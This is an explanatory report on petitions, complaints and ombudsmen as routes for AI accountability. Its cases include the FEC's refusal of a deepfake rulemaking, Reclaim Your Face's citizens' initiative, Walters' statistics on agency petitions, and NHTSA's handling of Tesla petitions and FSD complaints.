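# Petitions, complaints and ombudsmen as channels for AI accountability

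## What a duty to answer requires

Petitions, complaints and ombudsmen are formal channels through which people bring a problem to a public agency or a company. A citizen who wants a new law can petition for one, a customer who thinks a firm has broken the law can complain to a regulator, and someone whom a government office has treated badly can ask an ombudsman, an independent official, to investigate. Most of these channels are older than computers, but in recent years people have used them against artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler automated systems, including driving software, chatbots and programs that rank job applicants. The people affected by a system often notice a failure first, while the company or agency that runs the system holds the records that could explain the failure. Whether that company or agency has to respond can therefore affect whether people find out what went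 wrong.

Some laws create a *duty to answer*, a legal obligation on an agency or company to respond to a person's request, sometimes by a deadline and with reasons. Other laws give people a right to ask but don't require a response.

### The right to ask

The United States is the clearest example of a right to petition without a right to an answer. The First Amendment protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", but the Supreme Court has twice held that the amendment does not require the government to consider petitions.

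In *Smith v. Arkansas State Highway Employees* (1979), a state highway commission considered workers' grievances only if the workers filed them directly, and ignored grievances from their union. The U.S. Supreme Court found nothing unconstitutional in this, because the commission had neither stopped its employees from joining the union nor punished them for speaking. All it had done was "simply to ignore the union. That it is free to do." In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), twenty college instructors who did not belong to the faculty union challenged a state law under which administrators held official policy discussions only with the union's representatives. The Court ruled that the instructors had no constitutional right to make officials listen, partly because government makes so many decisions affecting so many people that it would "likely grind to a halt"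 if the Constitution fixed whose voices it must hear. But the Court added that a state may consult whom it pleases "absent statutory restrictions", so a legislature can create a duty to listen that the Constitution does not impose.

Both cases involved state bodies. A group named We the People later made the argument against the federal government, after sending Congress and several departments petitions with hundreds of questions about taxes, war powers and privacy. The group said it received "total silence", and some members stopped paying income tax in protest. In *We the People Foundation, Inc. v. United States of America*, Kavanaugh (2007) held for the federal appeals court in Washington that the two earlier rulings settled the matter and that Congress and the executive may choose whether to respond to petitions.

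Historians and lawyers still argue about whether the Supreme Court read the clause correctly. *A Short History of the Right To Petition Government* (Higginson 1986) showed that colonial assemblies routinely heard and answered petitions. In 1770 Connecticut's assembly passed fifteen laws on its own initiative and acted on more than 150 matters raised by petitioners. If the framers of the First Amendment had that practice in mind, the right to petition included a right to a response. The legal scholars Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman, whom Kavanaugh quoted, held that the right covers only petitioning. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, offers a reason to discount the colonial record: the assemblies also did the work of courts, which must deal with whatever people file. Higginson's examples lend this some support, since many of the Connecticut petitions concerned debts,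 divorces and inheritances. Judge Judith Rogers, concurring in the We the People case, pointed out that nobody had put the historical argument to the Supreme Court in *Knight*.

Unless the Supreme Court takes up that argument, a duty to answer a petition in the United States has to come from a statute or a rule. One federal statute creates such a duty for rulemaking petitions, which are formal requests that an agency issue, amend or repeal a rule.

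### How the duty grows stronger

Duties to answer vary a good deal in strength. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they may require an agency or company to receive a request, reply, reply by a deadline, give reasons, grant a remedy, and face a court if it fails in any of these. Actual schemes sometimes skip a step.

Even receiving a request involves conditions. Staff at the British parliamentary petitions website check each petition before publishing it. UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work* lists the grounds for refusal, which include duplicating an open petition and failing to ask for a clear action. Staff tell petitioners why their petition was rejected and, where they can, suggest another route.

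A duty to reply is weaker without a time limit, because an office can keep delaying without breaching it. British government departments have set themselves a target of answering letters from members of Parliament within 20 working days. According to the UK Government's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025*, departments received 181,927 such letters that year, 31% more than in 2024, and answered 71% of them on time. Freedom of information requests, by which anyone can ask a public body for documents, have the same 20-day limit, but it is set by law (Dearden 2026, answer to a parliamentary question, *Department for Business and Trade*). Missing the target for MPs' letters is embarrassing, but a department that misses the statutory limit has broken the law, and the requester can take the matter to a regulator.

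When a refusal includes reasons, the requester can see which fact or judgement led to it and dispute that fact or judgement. A British authority that withholds a document, for instance, must name the legal exemption it relies on.

U.S. credit reporting law shows what a remedy looks like. Under *15 U.S.C. § 1681i*, a credit bureau must investigate an entry that a consumer disputes, free of charge and within 30 days. It must promptly correct or delete the entry if it finds a mistake. The text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing service, also requires this if the bureau cannot verify the entry. The bureau then has five business days to tell the consumer the result in writing (U.S. Code, 2017). The consumer therefore does not have to prove the entry false. This puts the burden of missing evidence on the party that keeps the records, which helps anyone complaining about a system whose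 workings they cannot see.

Finally, people need a way to enforce the duty in court. Section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US federal agencies operate, lets people wronged by an agency's action ask a judge to review it. But access to a court is not enough by itself. In the We the People case, the judges agreed that Section 702 allowed the plaintiffs to sue for a reply, but ruled against them because no law gave them a right to one.

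### The kinds of channel

A *petition* asks for a change that would apply to everyone, usually a new rule or policy. The petitioner need not have been harmed, so a petition can in principle come before any harm occurs. A defect petition is a special type that formally asks the US road safety agency to investigate a vehicle for a safety defect. A *complaint* is a report by an affected person or group that a law has been broken or a product has failed. It normally concerns something that has already happened, and it asks an authority to apply existing rules.

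An *internal appeal* asks an organization to reconsider its decision, while *outside review* sends the dispute to an independent body. For example, a driver in England who contests a parking ticket from the local council writes first to the council, and if the council rejects the challenge, an independent adjudicator decides. The EU's Digital Services Act sets up a similar sequence for users of online platforms. Internal appeal is quick and cheap, but the organization is judging its own decision.

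An *ombudsman* is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies or firms, usually with power to recommend but not to order. Ombudsmen can typically ask for files that a complainant would never see, which may make up for their limited power. Many can also investigate without a complaint, which is called an own-motion investigation. This helps when a system harms people who do not know that a computer made the decision.

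### Signature petitions

Some petition schemes require an answer once a petition has enough signatures. In Britain a petition needs five supporters before the parliamentary website will publish it. At 10,000 signatures the government responds, and at 100,000 a committee of up to eleven MPs considers the petition for a debate, which it almost always grants. According to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*, both thresholds began as government promises, for debates in 2011 and for written replies in 2012. Most petitions that reach 10,000 signatures get a reply. In April 2026 UK Government and Parliament's *Petitions* listed 282 with a response and 20 still waiting. When a department is late, the committee can press it for a reply, as in the Petitions Committee's *Correspondence to the Under-Secretary of State for Home Office* (2026), which concerned two overdue replies.

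When the government replies to a petition, it often refuses the request. The petition "Stop the Chagos Deal" opposed an agreement over the Diego Garcia military base, and the government replied on 1 April 2026 that the agreement is vital to the country's defence. Most petitions never get a reply. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* asked the government to seek an international agreement against building AI that far exceeds human abilities. It had 56 signatures in mid-July 2026, four months after publication. An earlier request for an international coalition against the same technology never opened for signature because the website's staff judged it unclear, according to the UK Government and Parliament's page on *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence*.

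The European Citizens' Initiative allows EU citizens to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law. According to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026), an initiative needs at least seven organisers from seven member states and a million signatures within a year, with a minimum number in each of seven countries. Once an initiative meets these conditions, EU officials meet the organisers within one month, the European Parliament holds a public hearing within three, and the Commission must reply formally within six, explaining why it will or will not propose a law. The procedure sets strong requirements for reasons and deadlines but does not guarantee a remedy.

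Replies lead to different results. When an initiative asked for an EU-wide ban on conversion practices, which try to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, the European Commission promised to recommend in 2027 that member states adopt a ban. It answered an initiative on access to abortion by saying that governments may choose to use an existing EU fund. The Commission also credits initiatives with better drinking water rules and the publication of food safety studies, but it is reporting on its own performance, and other people were pressing for some of the same changes.

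"Reclaim Your Face", a coalition of digital rights groups, took this route on an AI question. It wanted to end biometric mass surveillance, the indiscriminate use of faces and other bodily traits to identify or profile people in public. The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. Its text called for EU law that "explicitly and specifically prohibits biometric mass surveillance" (reproduced in Council of the EU, 2021). Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* reports 78,092 signatures when collection closed on 1 August 2022. This was less than 8% of the million needed, so the Commission owed the organisers no meeting, hearing or reply.

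Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) attributed the campaign's shortfall in signatures to its own scruples. It argued that all six initiatives that had by then reached a million had used targeted advertising on social media, which a privacy campaign could hardly buy. The argument has some merit, as the two best-funded successful initiatives reported spending power of about €1.9 million and €2.2 million. But money cannot fully explain the difference. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's figures show that at least four successful initiatives reported less than €25,000, while Reclaim Your Face reported between €20,000 and €100,000. A signature threshold measures how widely a cause appeals, and a technical worry about cameras appeals to fewer people than the welfare of caged hens.

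The campaign nevertheless claimed results. In April 2021 the Commission's draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, included a limited ban, and in October the European Parliament adopted a non-binding report calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The coalition was also meeting legislators and sending open letters throughout, so nobody can say how much the signatures contributed.

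Complaints by some of the same groups did better. In May 2021 they complained about Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition, to data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce EU privacy law. Reclaim Your Face reports that the Italian authority fined the company €20 million in March 2022 and ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy, and that the Greek authority imposed the same fine that July. A lawful complaint concerning one affected person was enough to start the Greek case. The complaints could not produce a new ban because they asked regulators to apply existing law.

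### Four questions for any channel

A complaint may still force action on a problem that journalists or a company's own engineers already knew about, but it isn't the first warning. Reclaim Your Face registered its initiative three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, which was early enough to matter. The Clearview complaints came after the company had built its database.

*What was the time to first action?* This is the time between the first known report of a problem and the first official step on it. An agency that counts from the day it received a complaint will look faster than one that counts from the day somebody first raised the problem in public.

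The share of requests that received a reply and the share that led to a change need separate figures, each with its own denominator. The Commission has replied to 14 initiatives, which is all of those its results page lists as due a reply and about a tenth of the 136 it has registered. The share of requests granted is lower still, and it depends on whether a recommendation counts as granting a request for a ban.

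Colonial Connecticut faced a rising volume of petitions early on. By 1718 its assembly was refusing to hear disputes worth less than fifteen pounds, and it raised the fees for petitioning. Around 1770 it tried ending oral hearings, then restored them because the change had infringed people's rights. The US Congress at first tried to deal with every petition, and began its daily business by reading them out. In the 1830s, opponents of slavery organised petitions on a national scale, and in 1840 the House of Representatives resolved to receive no petitions for abolition. Higginson thought that volume alone might eventually have ended the duty to consider petitions, but that slavery made its end certain. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an office is overloaded or dislikes the requests, so when it says that it can no longer cope, it is worth finding out which requests it has stopped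 answering.

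## The petition for a US rule on election deepfakes

In the summer of 2023 Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, for a rule on deepfakes in campaign advertising. Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video made with AI, and the group feared that candidates would use them to show opponents saying things they had never said. The FEC had to answer because the request was a rulemaking petition, and after 434 days it refused to make the rule.

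### How a rulemaking petition works

Section 553(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act gives any "interested person" the right to petition for a rule. In practice almost anyone qualifies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking*, a guide for members of Congress, a 1947 Justice Department manual allowed agencies to turn away people whom the rule would not affect. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, takes petitions from any person and has published at least two from anonymous filers. People can petition independent commissions as well as departments under the president. They may ask for a binding regulation or for guidance, which explains how an agency interprets the law without binding anyone.

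An agency can grant the petition, deny it, or ask for public comment before deciding. If it grants the petition, it must still publish a proposed rule, take comments and issue a final version, and it cannot go beyond the powers Congress has given it. Section 555(b) of the Act requires the agency to deal with any matter put before it "within a reasonable time", but sets no fixed deadline. If the agency denies the petition, section 555(e) requires prompt notice and a "brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless the agency is repeating an earlier refusal or the reason is obvious.

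Congress has set firmer deadlines for a few subjects. The agency for truck and bus safety has 180 days to respond to a petition, and the government has 90 days, where practicable, to make a first finding on a request to protect an endangered species. Most other petitions have only the general standard. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, found that few agencies had any official procedure for petitions. Its nonbinding recommendation, *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2014), urged each agency to set a target for responding, such as 6, 12 or 18 months, to explain a denial in more than a brief statement, and not to routinely cite a lack of resources.

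### Delay and refusal in court

A petitioner who gets no reply can ask a court to order one, though judges treat such an order as a drastic remedy. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters, 2019) describes a case in which a federal appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to respond to a petition to ban chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that research links to brain damage in children. The EPA had left the petition unanswered for nearly nine years, a delay the court called "egregious." Few petitioners go to court. Threatening to sue can also backfire, because the agency can end the dispute by denying the petition.

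The leading case on denied petitions is *Massachusetts v. EPA*. According to the Congressional Research Service, it began in 1999, when a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA took public comments and refused in 2003. It argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over these gases. It also gave policy reasons, including a wish to avoid piecemeal regulation and to stay out of the president's foreign policy.

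The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in 2007 by five votes to four. Courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law against a particular offender. The majority held that they can review a refusal to make a rule, since such refusals are less frequent, depend more on legal questions and come with a public explanation. It described this review as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential", because an agency has to choose how to use its limited staff and money. Yet it rejected each of the EPA's policy reasons for having no basis in the Clean Air Act. The EPA had to find reasons in the statute or grant the petition, and it granted the petition.

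Lower courts have mostly followed the majority's description of the standard rather than the example it set. One case, unrelated to AI, involved a petition by Hugh McKinney, a retired Army first sergeant. A roadside bomb in Iraq injured his brain in 2005, and he had a stroke 21 months later. As the Federal Circuit's *McKinney v. Secretary of Veterans Affairs* (2026) recounts, the Army refused him a payment under a military insurance scheme because it classed the stroke as a disease, not a traumatic injury. In March 2015 he petitioned the Department of Veterans Affairs to extend the scheme to illnesses caused by explosions.

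*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by McKinney's lawyer, Watkins (2026), gives his client's side of what followed. The department denied the petition within five months, withdrew the denial when McKinney went to court, promised a rulemaking by 2017, and issued its final refusal on 15 March 2023, after 2,921 days. It consulted medical experts without showing them the petition. McKinney had based his argument on the idea that brain injuries follow a "disease process", a phrase he used 34 times. The phrase appeared once in the final refusal, in a description of someone else's comment. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, called the delay "regrettable" but found no bad faith. It held that the department had dealt with the substance of the argument, and that there were no grounds for setting the refusal aside under such a deferential standard.

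McKinney then asked the Supreme Court to overrule that part of *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Watkins argued that the Act sets a single test for all agency action and that nothing in its text supports a weaker one for refusals. The brief also tied the standard to *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024. The textual argument is serious. The *Chevron* argument is weaker, because an agency that puts a request aside to work on something else is setting priorities, not interpreting a law. It does matter for refusals that rest on a legal reading, such as a claim that the agency has no power to make a rule, because judges can now decide for themselves whether that reading is right. They will probably still defer to an agency that simply prefers to proceed case by case.

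The Supreme Court declined to hear McKinney on 1 June 2026, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *McKinney v. Collins* (2026). The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, but it leaves the deferential standard in force. Before a judge applies that standard, petitioners must also show standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. Savitz argued in *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight* that courts misapply this requirement to people challenging the denial of their own petitions.

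### Two requests to the election commission

The FEC has six members, no more than three from any one party, and it needs four votes to act. The law that Public Citizen relied on bans two kinds of "fraudulent misrepresentation". Candidates and their agents may not pretend to speak or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party, and nobody may pretend to represent a candidate or party in order to raise money.

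The FEC split 3–3 in June 2023 over Public Citizen's first request, so it did not invite public comments. The law firm blog Inside Political Law reported that the Republican members, led by Allen Dickerson, thought the agency had no authority over deepfake advertisements without a new law from Congress. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair, was also "skeptical" of its authority but voted to publish the request, hoping for useful comments. Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, called the result "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency".

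Public Citizen filed again on 13 July 2023, this time naming the regulation it wanted to amend and proposing the wording. The amendment would ban candidates from misrepresenting their opponents through deliberately false AI-generated content, unless the advertisement clearly disclosed that AI had made the content and that the events were not real. On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to publish the petition. Dickerson voted in favour but repeated that this was a matter for Congress and warned of "serious First Amendment concerns". The call for comments appeared on 16 August and ran for two months. More than 2,000 people and organisations replied, including members of Congress and party committees.

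Much of the legal argument was about impersonation, not AI. Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former head of the national infectious diseases institute. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* summarises the dispute that followed. The Republican National Committee argued that the law bans impersonation, not deception in general, so the images were lawful as long as the DeSantis campaign did not claim to act for Trump. Public Citizen considered a malicious deepfake of a candidate fraudulent misrepresentation in itself. Even supporters of a rule conceded that this part of the ban binds only candidates and their agents, which leaves out political action committees, the separate groups that raise and spend money on elections.

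Commenters also disagreed about free speech. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, argued that FEC officials could not reliably judge whether an image like the hug was meant to do damage, and that a rule might deter people from making parody. Public Citizen had offered exceptions for parody and for advertisements that disclose the use of AI. Two other groups, the Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy, thought that a rule against fraudulent campaign messages would strengthen First Amendment values.

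On 19 September 2024, 47 days before the presidential election, the commission voted not to open a rulemaking.

### What the commission adopted instead

At the same meeting the commissioners adopted an *interpretive rule*, a statement of how an agency reads existing law. According to the FEC news item *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses, so it covers AI-generated media in the same way as forged signatures or altered documents.

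Under the interpretive rule, a candidate who clones an opponent's voice and sends out damaging messages that appear to come from the opponent's campaign cannot escape the ban by arguing that the law never mentions AI. The rule does not settle the case that worried Public Citizen most. In early 2023 a deepfake appeared to show Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, shrugging off killings by police. If a candidate for Congress ran a similar clip of an opponent in an advertisement under the candidate's own name, the Republican National Committee would consider it lawful because the candidate claims to speak only for their own campaign, while Public Citizen would consider it illegal because the clip attributes to the opponent words they never said. The interpretive rule is consistent with either reading, and it lacks the binding force of a regulation.

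Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the FEC's powers were limited but listed other questions it could have answered. According to The Regulatory Review, these included how to recognise fraudulent misrepresentation, what difference a disclaimer makes, and whether a deepfake has to be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. Weintraub thought the commission could have issued a rule before the election if it had moved faster. Sean Cooksey, the Republican chair, replied in effect that it was not the commission's place to issue one. Congress was considering several bills on deceptive AI in elections, which Cooksey took as a sign that existing law did not cover the subject. Cooksey also thought the FEC had too little experience with it to write a general rule.

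Case-by-case decisions suit elections badly, although they let an agency learn from real facts before it commits itself. A ruling on a deepfake is likely to come after people have voted, and until the first ruling no campaign knows what is allowed. Deciding case by case also requires a commission that can vote. In spring 2025, departures left the FEC with fewer than four members, too few to open a rulemaking or pursue an enforcement case. The 2024 notice had declined a rulemaking only "at this time", but the FEC cannot reconsider without four members.

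In the summer of 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, proposed that radio and television stations announce when a political advertisement contains AI-generated content. After the FEC's refusal, members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a right over imitations of their voice and likeness. The sponsors did not expect it to pass that year.

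### How the answer compares with other petitions

The best evidence on what normally happens to petitions comes from Walters, who followed all 290 that three agencies received between 2000 and early 2016. The agencies were the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Department of Agriculture's meat and poultry inspection service, and the road safety agency. The study left out the road safety agency's defect petitions, which go through a separate channel.

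| Stage | Petitions | Share of all 290 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 290 | 100% | |
| Answered | 175 | 60% | 60% |
| Granted | 63 | 22% | 36% |
| Final rule issued | 40 | 14% | 63% |

A petition counted as granted when the agency agreed to start a rulemaking. The grant rate was 36% among answered petitions, but a person about to file has odds closer to one in five of a grant and about one in seven of a final rule. Some grants came late in the period, so a few more rules probably followed after the count ended.

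Half of the answered petitions received an answer within 573 days and a quarter within 264, while the slowest took 3,805 days, more than ten years. The FEC took 434 days, which is faster than the median and looks fairly prompt. The typical petitioner waits longer than 573 days, because the median leaves out the 115 petitions that were still unanswered when the study ended.

The Federal Election Commission's response looks less prompt when measured against the election date. Public Citizen filed its second petition 481 days before the presidential vote, which was early by most standards. The commission published the petition after 34 days but took 434 days in total to decide on it, 339 of them after the comment period had closed.

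Businesses filed 170 of the 290 petitions in the study. Walters estimated that once an agency had answered, businesses had a 41% chance of a grant and everyone else had a 28% chance. Industry associations had the highest rate, at 52%, followed by single firms and public interest groups, both at 34%, and individuals, at 20%. Public interest groups were the least likely to get an answer. They received one for 35 of their 78 petitions, so only about 15% of their petitions were granted. Individuals got an answer more than 70% of the time, but it was usually a denial.

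Agencies also preferred small technical corrections. Among the petitions they answered, they granted 41.5% of requests to loosen a rule and 25.5% of requests to tighten one. In a typical business petition, a group of carmakers asked the road safety agency in 2007 for a more flexible list of child seats for testing airbags, because the seats on the existing list were so old that manufacturers could no longer buy them. Occasionally an ordinary person's petition led to a new protection. Justine May's recreational vehicle kept blowing its tyres because its fittings overloaded them, and the manufacturer said that no regulation required it to report how much weight the vehicle could carry. May petitioned for such a rule, and the agency acted on the request. Walters concluded that agencies mostly use petitions to adjust what they already do, and found little sign that businesses control agencies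 through petitions.

Public Citizen's petition was of an unpromising kind, a public interest group's request for a tighter rule on a matter of policy. The group presented it as a clarification of existing law, which is closer to what agencies like to grant, but this made it easy for the FEC to reply that the law was already clear.

These figures have several limitations. The data are more than ten years old and stop before the first Trump administration. Walters chose the three agencies partly because their records were accessible, and none of them has its members split evenly between two parties, as the FEC does when it is full. Walters sorted the petitions by hand, and a research assistant who re-sorted a sample agreed with Walters in 82.5% of cases on whether a petition sought looser rules, which is only moderate agreement after adjusting for chance. The search may also have missed some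 replies, because agencies publish them in different places.

### New petitions on AI in 2026

Petitions about AI have since reached other agencies. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, published one from Andrew Gonzalez in the Federal Register. It asks for a rule that would make companies disclose AI systems they use to profile customers and manipulate prices. The FTC said it would not consider the petition's merits until comments closed on 23 February.

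*FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) reported that Chris Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, told a privacy conference on 27 January that "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules. Mufarrige was not speaking about Gonzalez's petition and has no vote on it, but his remark offers little encouragement to a petitioner who needs the commission to start a rulemaking. In mid-July, almost five months after comments closed, the Federal Register's page for the petition showed no decision.

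The SEC has received several petitions of this kind. On 7 August 2026 Ali Afshar, the founder of an organisation called Age Reversal Unity, asked it to let AI systems qualify for work that now requires a registered securities professional. *Petition for Rulemaking to Establish a Regulatory Pathway* (Afshar, 2026) proposes that the systems take the industry's examinations and extra tests covering areas such as invented facts, market manipulation and resistance to malicious instructions. A company would be legally responsible for each system, and a pilot programme could limit the number of clients and the sums involved. Unlike Public Citizen, Afshar wants a rule that would permit AI systems to do this work, subject to conditions.

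Candace Arthur, a restructuring lawyer, filed an earlier petition on 9 February to make public companies disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks. Arthur modeled it on the SEC's 2023 rules on cybersecurity disclosure. Empty Set LLC, a small firm, supported the idea in its *Public Comment on SEC Petition for Rulemaking 4-882* (2026) and stressed Arthur's view that careless use of AI endangers investors' capital. Other petitions that summer concerned company spending on computing power for AI.

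The SEC's list of petitions, which runs to 7 October 2026, shows no reply to Afshar or Arthur. By then Afshar had waited two months and Arthur eight, and neither wait is unusual by Walters' figures. The SEC's procedure sets no deadline. Staff study each petition and make a recommendation, and the SEC tells the petitioner of any action it takes.

The number of petitions appears to be growing. The same list contains 46 filed between January and early October 2026, compared with 29 in all of 2025. The three agencies in Walters' study had seen a fairly steady decline. Even modest numbers can strain an agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained in 2013 that a rise in petitions had become "a significant resource challenge". Agencies cannot legally discard a petition unread, and each one may need review by lawyers and technical staff.

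### What a refused petition is worth

Most petitions fail, so much of the case for the procedure depends on what a failed petition achieves. Its defenders say that a petition turns an agency's silence into a decision, which people can challenge in court. They add that the agency has to state its reasons in public, where Congress, journalists and later petitioners can examine them, and that if it asks for comments, it may learn things its staff did not know. Walters adds that people care about being heard as well as about winning, and that groups have long used petitions to recruit supporters. But Watkins quotes a later article by Walters that calls the route to court "a false hope" when judges barely review the agency's decision.

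The FEC put few reasons on the record for refusing the petition. *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the official notice of the refusal, explains the decision in a few sentences: the choice lies within the commission's discretion, the statute is "technology neutral", and the commission will apply it case by case. The notice mentions who sent comments and that their views varied, but it does not address whether a fake clip of an opponent counts as misrepresentation, which had divided the commenters. The separate statements by Cooksey and Weintraub, which the Act did not require, explain more about why the commissioners refused.

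A lawsuit would have had poor prospects because the commissioners, intentionally or not, chose the ground that was easiest to defend. FEC regulations let the agency consider the desirability of proceeding case by case when it decides a petition, and judges are most likely to defer to this sort of choice. The dispute about the FEC's authority would have given a court a legal question to decide, but the official notice did not rely on it.

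The comments were more useful. In them, the Republican National Committee took the position that images like the one of Trump and Fauci hugging are legal, and supporters of a rule admitted that it would not cover political action committees. They show that a law on election deepfakes has to cover deception as well as impersonation, and groups as well as candidates. The petition did not bring the subject to Congress, where a bill to regulate AI in campaign advertisements was introduced in May 2023, before either vote on Public Citizen's proposal.

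Public Citizen had to file twice to get this record. Its first request ended in a tied vote and drew no comments, and the Act doesn't require an agency to ask for them. Afshar's petition asks in advance for a more detailed refusal. If the SEC lacks the power to act, Afshar wants it to name the statutes that prevent it and the changes Congress would have to make. The SEC can decline to do that too, since a brief statement of grounds is enough.

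An invitation to comment also achieves little if few people notice it. Public Citizen is an established group with a press office, and its petition concerned a presidential election. The FTC published Gonzalez's petition and invited comments in the same way, but received only eight.

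## Defect petitions and owner complaints about Tesla's driving software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, receives rulemaking petitions, including some of those Walters counted. People who think a vehicle already on the road is dangerous can also file a defect petition, which NHTSA must grant or deny, or send a complaint, which it adds to a database but doesn't have to answer. In 2026 NHTSA denied two defect petitions about Tesla cars. During the same period it was running three inquiries into Tesla's driving software, and owners' complaints helped to start two of them.

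The largest inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), an optional system that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways. Despite the name, Tesla classifies FSD as partial automation. The driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for obeying traffic law.

### What each route requires

Section 30162 of title 49 of the U.S. Code gives NHTSA 120 days to grant or deny a defect petition. If NHTSA grants the petition, it opens an investigation, which may lead to a recall. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register. A petitioner has little chance of overturning a denial in court, because the denial is a decision not to enforce the law against one company rather than a refusal to make a rule.

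Complaining takes much less work than petitioning, because an owner describes what happened and needs no legal argument. The owner gets a thank-you in return. One email published by NHTSA (2023), dated 14 June 2023, confirms a complaint and calls it a "public service". Two days later the owner replied to the help desk for the agency's computer system, saying that many new Model 3 cars had the same serious problem and that it had been a close brush with death, and adding "Please help".

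NHTSA puts owners' complaints in a public database, with personal details removed. Staff in its Office of Defects Investigation look through them for patterns. If a pattern worries them, they can open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation, and later upgrade it to an engineering analysis. Either stage can end in a recall, a change by the manufacturer or no action.

### The two petitions NHTSA denied

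The two petitions concern pedals and door releases, not driving software, so they are only indirect evidence of how NHTSA would treat a petition about FSD.

Costas Lakafossis filed the pedal petition in March 2023, asking for a recall of every Tesla built since 2013, about 2.26 million cars. Lakafossis argued that a Tesla's controls differ from a petrol car's in ways that make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal and accelerate unexpectedly. NHTSA published its refusal, *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2026), on 30 March 2026, having taken about nine times as long as the law allows. NHTSA reviewed its own data and the material Lakafossis and Tesla submitted, and concluded that the conditions described in the petition did not indicate a safety defect.

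This claim would be hard for an outsider to prove. Drivers of every make of car sometimes press the wrong pedal, so a list of Tesla crashes with that cause is not enough. Lakafossis needed evidence that Tesla drivers make the mistake more often, or that the layout leads them to make it.

Kevin Clouse petitioned NHTSA about the 2022 Model 3, whose doors open electrically, so occupants need a mechanical release if the power fails. Clouse said this release was hard to reach and recognise, and so broke the federal standard on door locks and latches. NHTSA received the petition on 24 November 2025 and denied it on 22 July 2026, after 240 days, which is twice the legal limit.

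NHTSA accepted that a hidden release could trap people in a crash or fire. But NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026) reports that the agency had only one complaint on file about the release in roughly 179,000 cars of that model and year, and it concerned the same car as the petition. The owner's manual shows where to find the front release, although the rear doors have none. The standard that Clouse cited sets no requirements for a release's location or labeling. In its formal notice, *Denial of a petition to open a defect investigation*, the agency added that more investigation was unlikely to find a defect and that rulemaking suited the issue better.

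NHTSA had received a rulemaking petition on the same hazard 20 days before Clouse's and had by then granted it. That petition asked for a standard requiring a "robust and obvious" way out of every motor vehicle. NHTSA may still decide not to issue the standard.

NHTSA received a defect petition about Tesla's driving software on 23 September 2026. The petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency began evaluating on 9 October whether to grant the petition. The evidence is thin, because the fleet has only about 1,000 cars and nobody has reported a crash of this kind. The 120-day period for a decision ends on 21 January 2027.

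### The complaints about red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, covering almost 2.9 million cars. Drivers had reported that it went through red lights and steered into lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists the evidence the agency had at the start:

| Origin of the report | Reports | Crashes | Injuries |
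|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' complaints | 44 | 3 | 5 |
| Company crash reports and media reports | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| Total | 58 | 14 | 23 |

Owners supplied three-quarters of the reports but described only three of the 14 crashes. Companies have to report certain crashes but not near misses in which the driver brakes in time, so NHTSA would have had few records of those without the owners' complaints. The complaints alone would have given it many accounts of near misses but few of injuries.

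NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six company crash reports about Teslas using FSD at red lights. In each of the six crashes, the Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles, and four of the crashes injured people. Some of the cars had stopped properly before moving off again. Several incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA's staff consulted the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, and took the repetition as a sign that the fault might be reproducible. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that intersection.

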